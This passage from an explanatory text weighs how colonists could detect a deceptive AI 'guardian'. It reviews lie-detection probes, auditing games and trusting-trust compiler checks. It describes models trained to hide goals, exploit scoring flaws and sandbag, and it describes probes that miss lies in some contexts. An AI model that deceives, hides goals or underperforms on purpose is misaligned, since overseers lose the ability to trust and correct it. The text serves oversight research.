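Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. To test whether the probes detected more than suspicious wording, they used two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. Only one model had that goal, so only its denial was a lie. A probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

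Another test used a model trained to promote a fictional company's services to business customers but behave normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, a probe caught 94 percent of the lies, with false alarms on 2 percent of honest denials. When it denied the goal to free users, the probe raised an alarm 2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense believe the denial when it is talking to free users. A guardian also plays many roles, and a probe that worked while the guardian discussed engineering with adults might detect nothing while it comforted a toddler.

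Zhang and colleagues also tried probes on their everyday tasks. They ran records of other models' work through a separate, openly available model and used the probes to read that model's activity. The table shows how much the results depend on the number of false alarms people will accept.

| What the probe looked for | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of a hidden goal, to a business customer | 94% of lies | 2% of honest denials |
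| Denial of the same goal, to a free user | 2% of denials | 2% of honest denials |
| False reports on everyday tasks | 19% of runs | 1% of turns |
| False reports on everyday tasks | 57% of runs | 2% of turns |
| False reports on everyday tasks | 100% of runs | 5% of turns |

False alarms in the last row are counted per turn, and the agents took an average of 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, about 56 percent of honest runs of that length would set off at least one. The row's seemingly perfect result is also based on only 37 runs with false reports.

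A probe meant to detect lies can learn to track something other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and many failed to flag the resulting falsehoods. All eight also failed at least one of three tests for confusing truth with something else, such as obedience to instructions. A new probe passed all three. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on models following honest instructions could score near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every lie as more truthful than the truth. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive situations scored a perfect 1.000 on the same task.

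Even an ideal probe of this kind would miss two of the colony's main problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements that the model believes are false, so the probe would not detect a guardian that left out the low reading without saying anything untrue, or one that believed 21 percent oxygen was safe at low pressure.

### Auditing exercises

Auditors can combine all these methods, and researchers have tested how well that works by having them examine models with planted secrets. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal, and the team that could only talk to the model did not.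 Colonists who could only question their guardian would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

That exercise had one guilty model and no innocent ones, so it couldn't show how often auditors make false accusations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which were hiding some of their abilities. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the guilty models and accusing all three innocent ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. The innocent models had been designed to be confusing, so ordinary ones might be easier to clear.

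Retraining was more reliable at stopping deliberate underperformance than at identifying which models were doing it. Training on a single correct example brought both deliberately underperforming models to full strength, but it sometimes improved the other models too. In the colony, a guardian might claim that it can't teach anyone to run the oxygen plant. If brief retraining made it a good teacher, the colonists would get their lessons but still wouldn't know whether it had lied. To retrain it, they would need the power to change the guardian and equipment they could trust.

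### Tools supplied by the suspect

Most of the colony's test equipment would run on software that came from the guardian. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the danger of trusting software from someone else in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write readable source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the code a machine runs. Thompson showed that a corrupt compiler could add hidden instructions to the programs it translates, including new versions of the compiler itself, so someone could read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong.

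David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Colonists who suspected the guardian's compiler could check it in three steps if they had its source code and the designers had packed a small compiler of their own.

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the designers' compiler. The result should work as the source code says, though its machine code will look different from the suspect's.
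2. Use that result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the new program with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden addition and was made by translating its own source code, the two should be identical, because the same instructions produced both. A hidden addition would normally make them differ. The designers' compiler can be slow and clumsy because it is used only once. It mustn't contain the same hidden addition, and both compilers must translate the code in a repeatable way.

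A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code. This would be practical for the machine that checks the log's hashes or the software that runs a probe. It would not show whether the guardian can be trusted, because the guardian's judgement comes from training and decades of experience, not from readable source code. A probe also needs accurate signals. If its wiring passed through a part the guardian could alter, even sound software could receive false data. Designers should install the probe's connections before launch and seal them so that colonists can see any later change.

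### What one alarm means

Suppose the colonists have a test that catches a deceptive guardian 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm on an honest one 5 percent of the time. Before the test, they think there is a 1 percent chance that their guardian is deceiving them. The test then raises an alarm.

In 10,000 colonies like this one, 100 guardians would be deceptive and 9,900 would be honest. The test would raise an alarm for 90 of the deceptive guardians and 495 of the honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms would therefore be correct, so a guardian that sets off the alarm has about a 15 percent chance of being deceptive. If a second, independent test of the same quality also raised an alarm, that chance would rise to about 77 percent; if it didn't, the chance would fall to about 2 percent.

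The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows.

| Chance of deception before testing | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Running the same probe again would not be an independent test, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time might cause another. Suppose a second alarm from that probe would follow the first 95 percent of the time if the guardian was deceptive and 50 percent if it was honest. After two alarms, the probability that the guardian was deceptive would then be only about 26 percent. A measurement of the air or a blood test would be a much better second test than another probe.

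Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. If the tests were weekly and their results independent, an honest guardian would set off at least one false alarm in 93 percent of years. The colonists might learn to ignore alarms, so they should decide in advance which second test to run after each one.

### What to do at 15 percent

A guardian with a 15 percent chance of being dishonest is probably honest, and the colonists need it to keep 160 children alive. But few parents would leave a child with a carer who was that likely to lie about the child's safety.

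Halting the guardian at this point would make sense only if leaving a deceptive one in charge would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as halting an honest one. Whether it would depends largely on what the colonists have prepared. If they have a month of oxygen and simple controllers that can run the nursery, a needless halt might cause only a few difficult days. If the guardian runs the only air plant, a halt could kill everyone, and they should look for a less drastic option.

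Several steps would do little harm even if the guardian was honest. The colonists could copy the latest log fingerprint, collect air and blood samples, and refuse consent to anything irreversible until they had the results. If the alarm was about the evening vitamins, they could stop taking them for a week. If it was about the dormitory, they could move the children to another room and measure the air there themselves. These steps would also protect the children from a malfunction, which the colonists can't yet rule out.

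The colonists would eventually have to ask the guardian about the alarm. An honest guardian might explain it in a minute, but asking would warn a deceptive one, so they should secure the samples first. They should also tell every adult, because a small group investigating in secret could make a mistake that nobody else could correct.

If the second test was also positive, the 77 percent chance would justify taking the air supply and the medicines out of the guardian's control, provided the colonists could run them. They should agree on these steps before any alarm, because they would be judging the only parent most of them have ever had. Some would find a reason to dismiss any evidence, and others might want to halt the guardian immediately.
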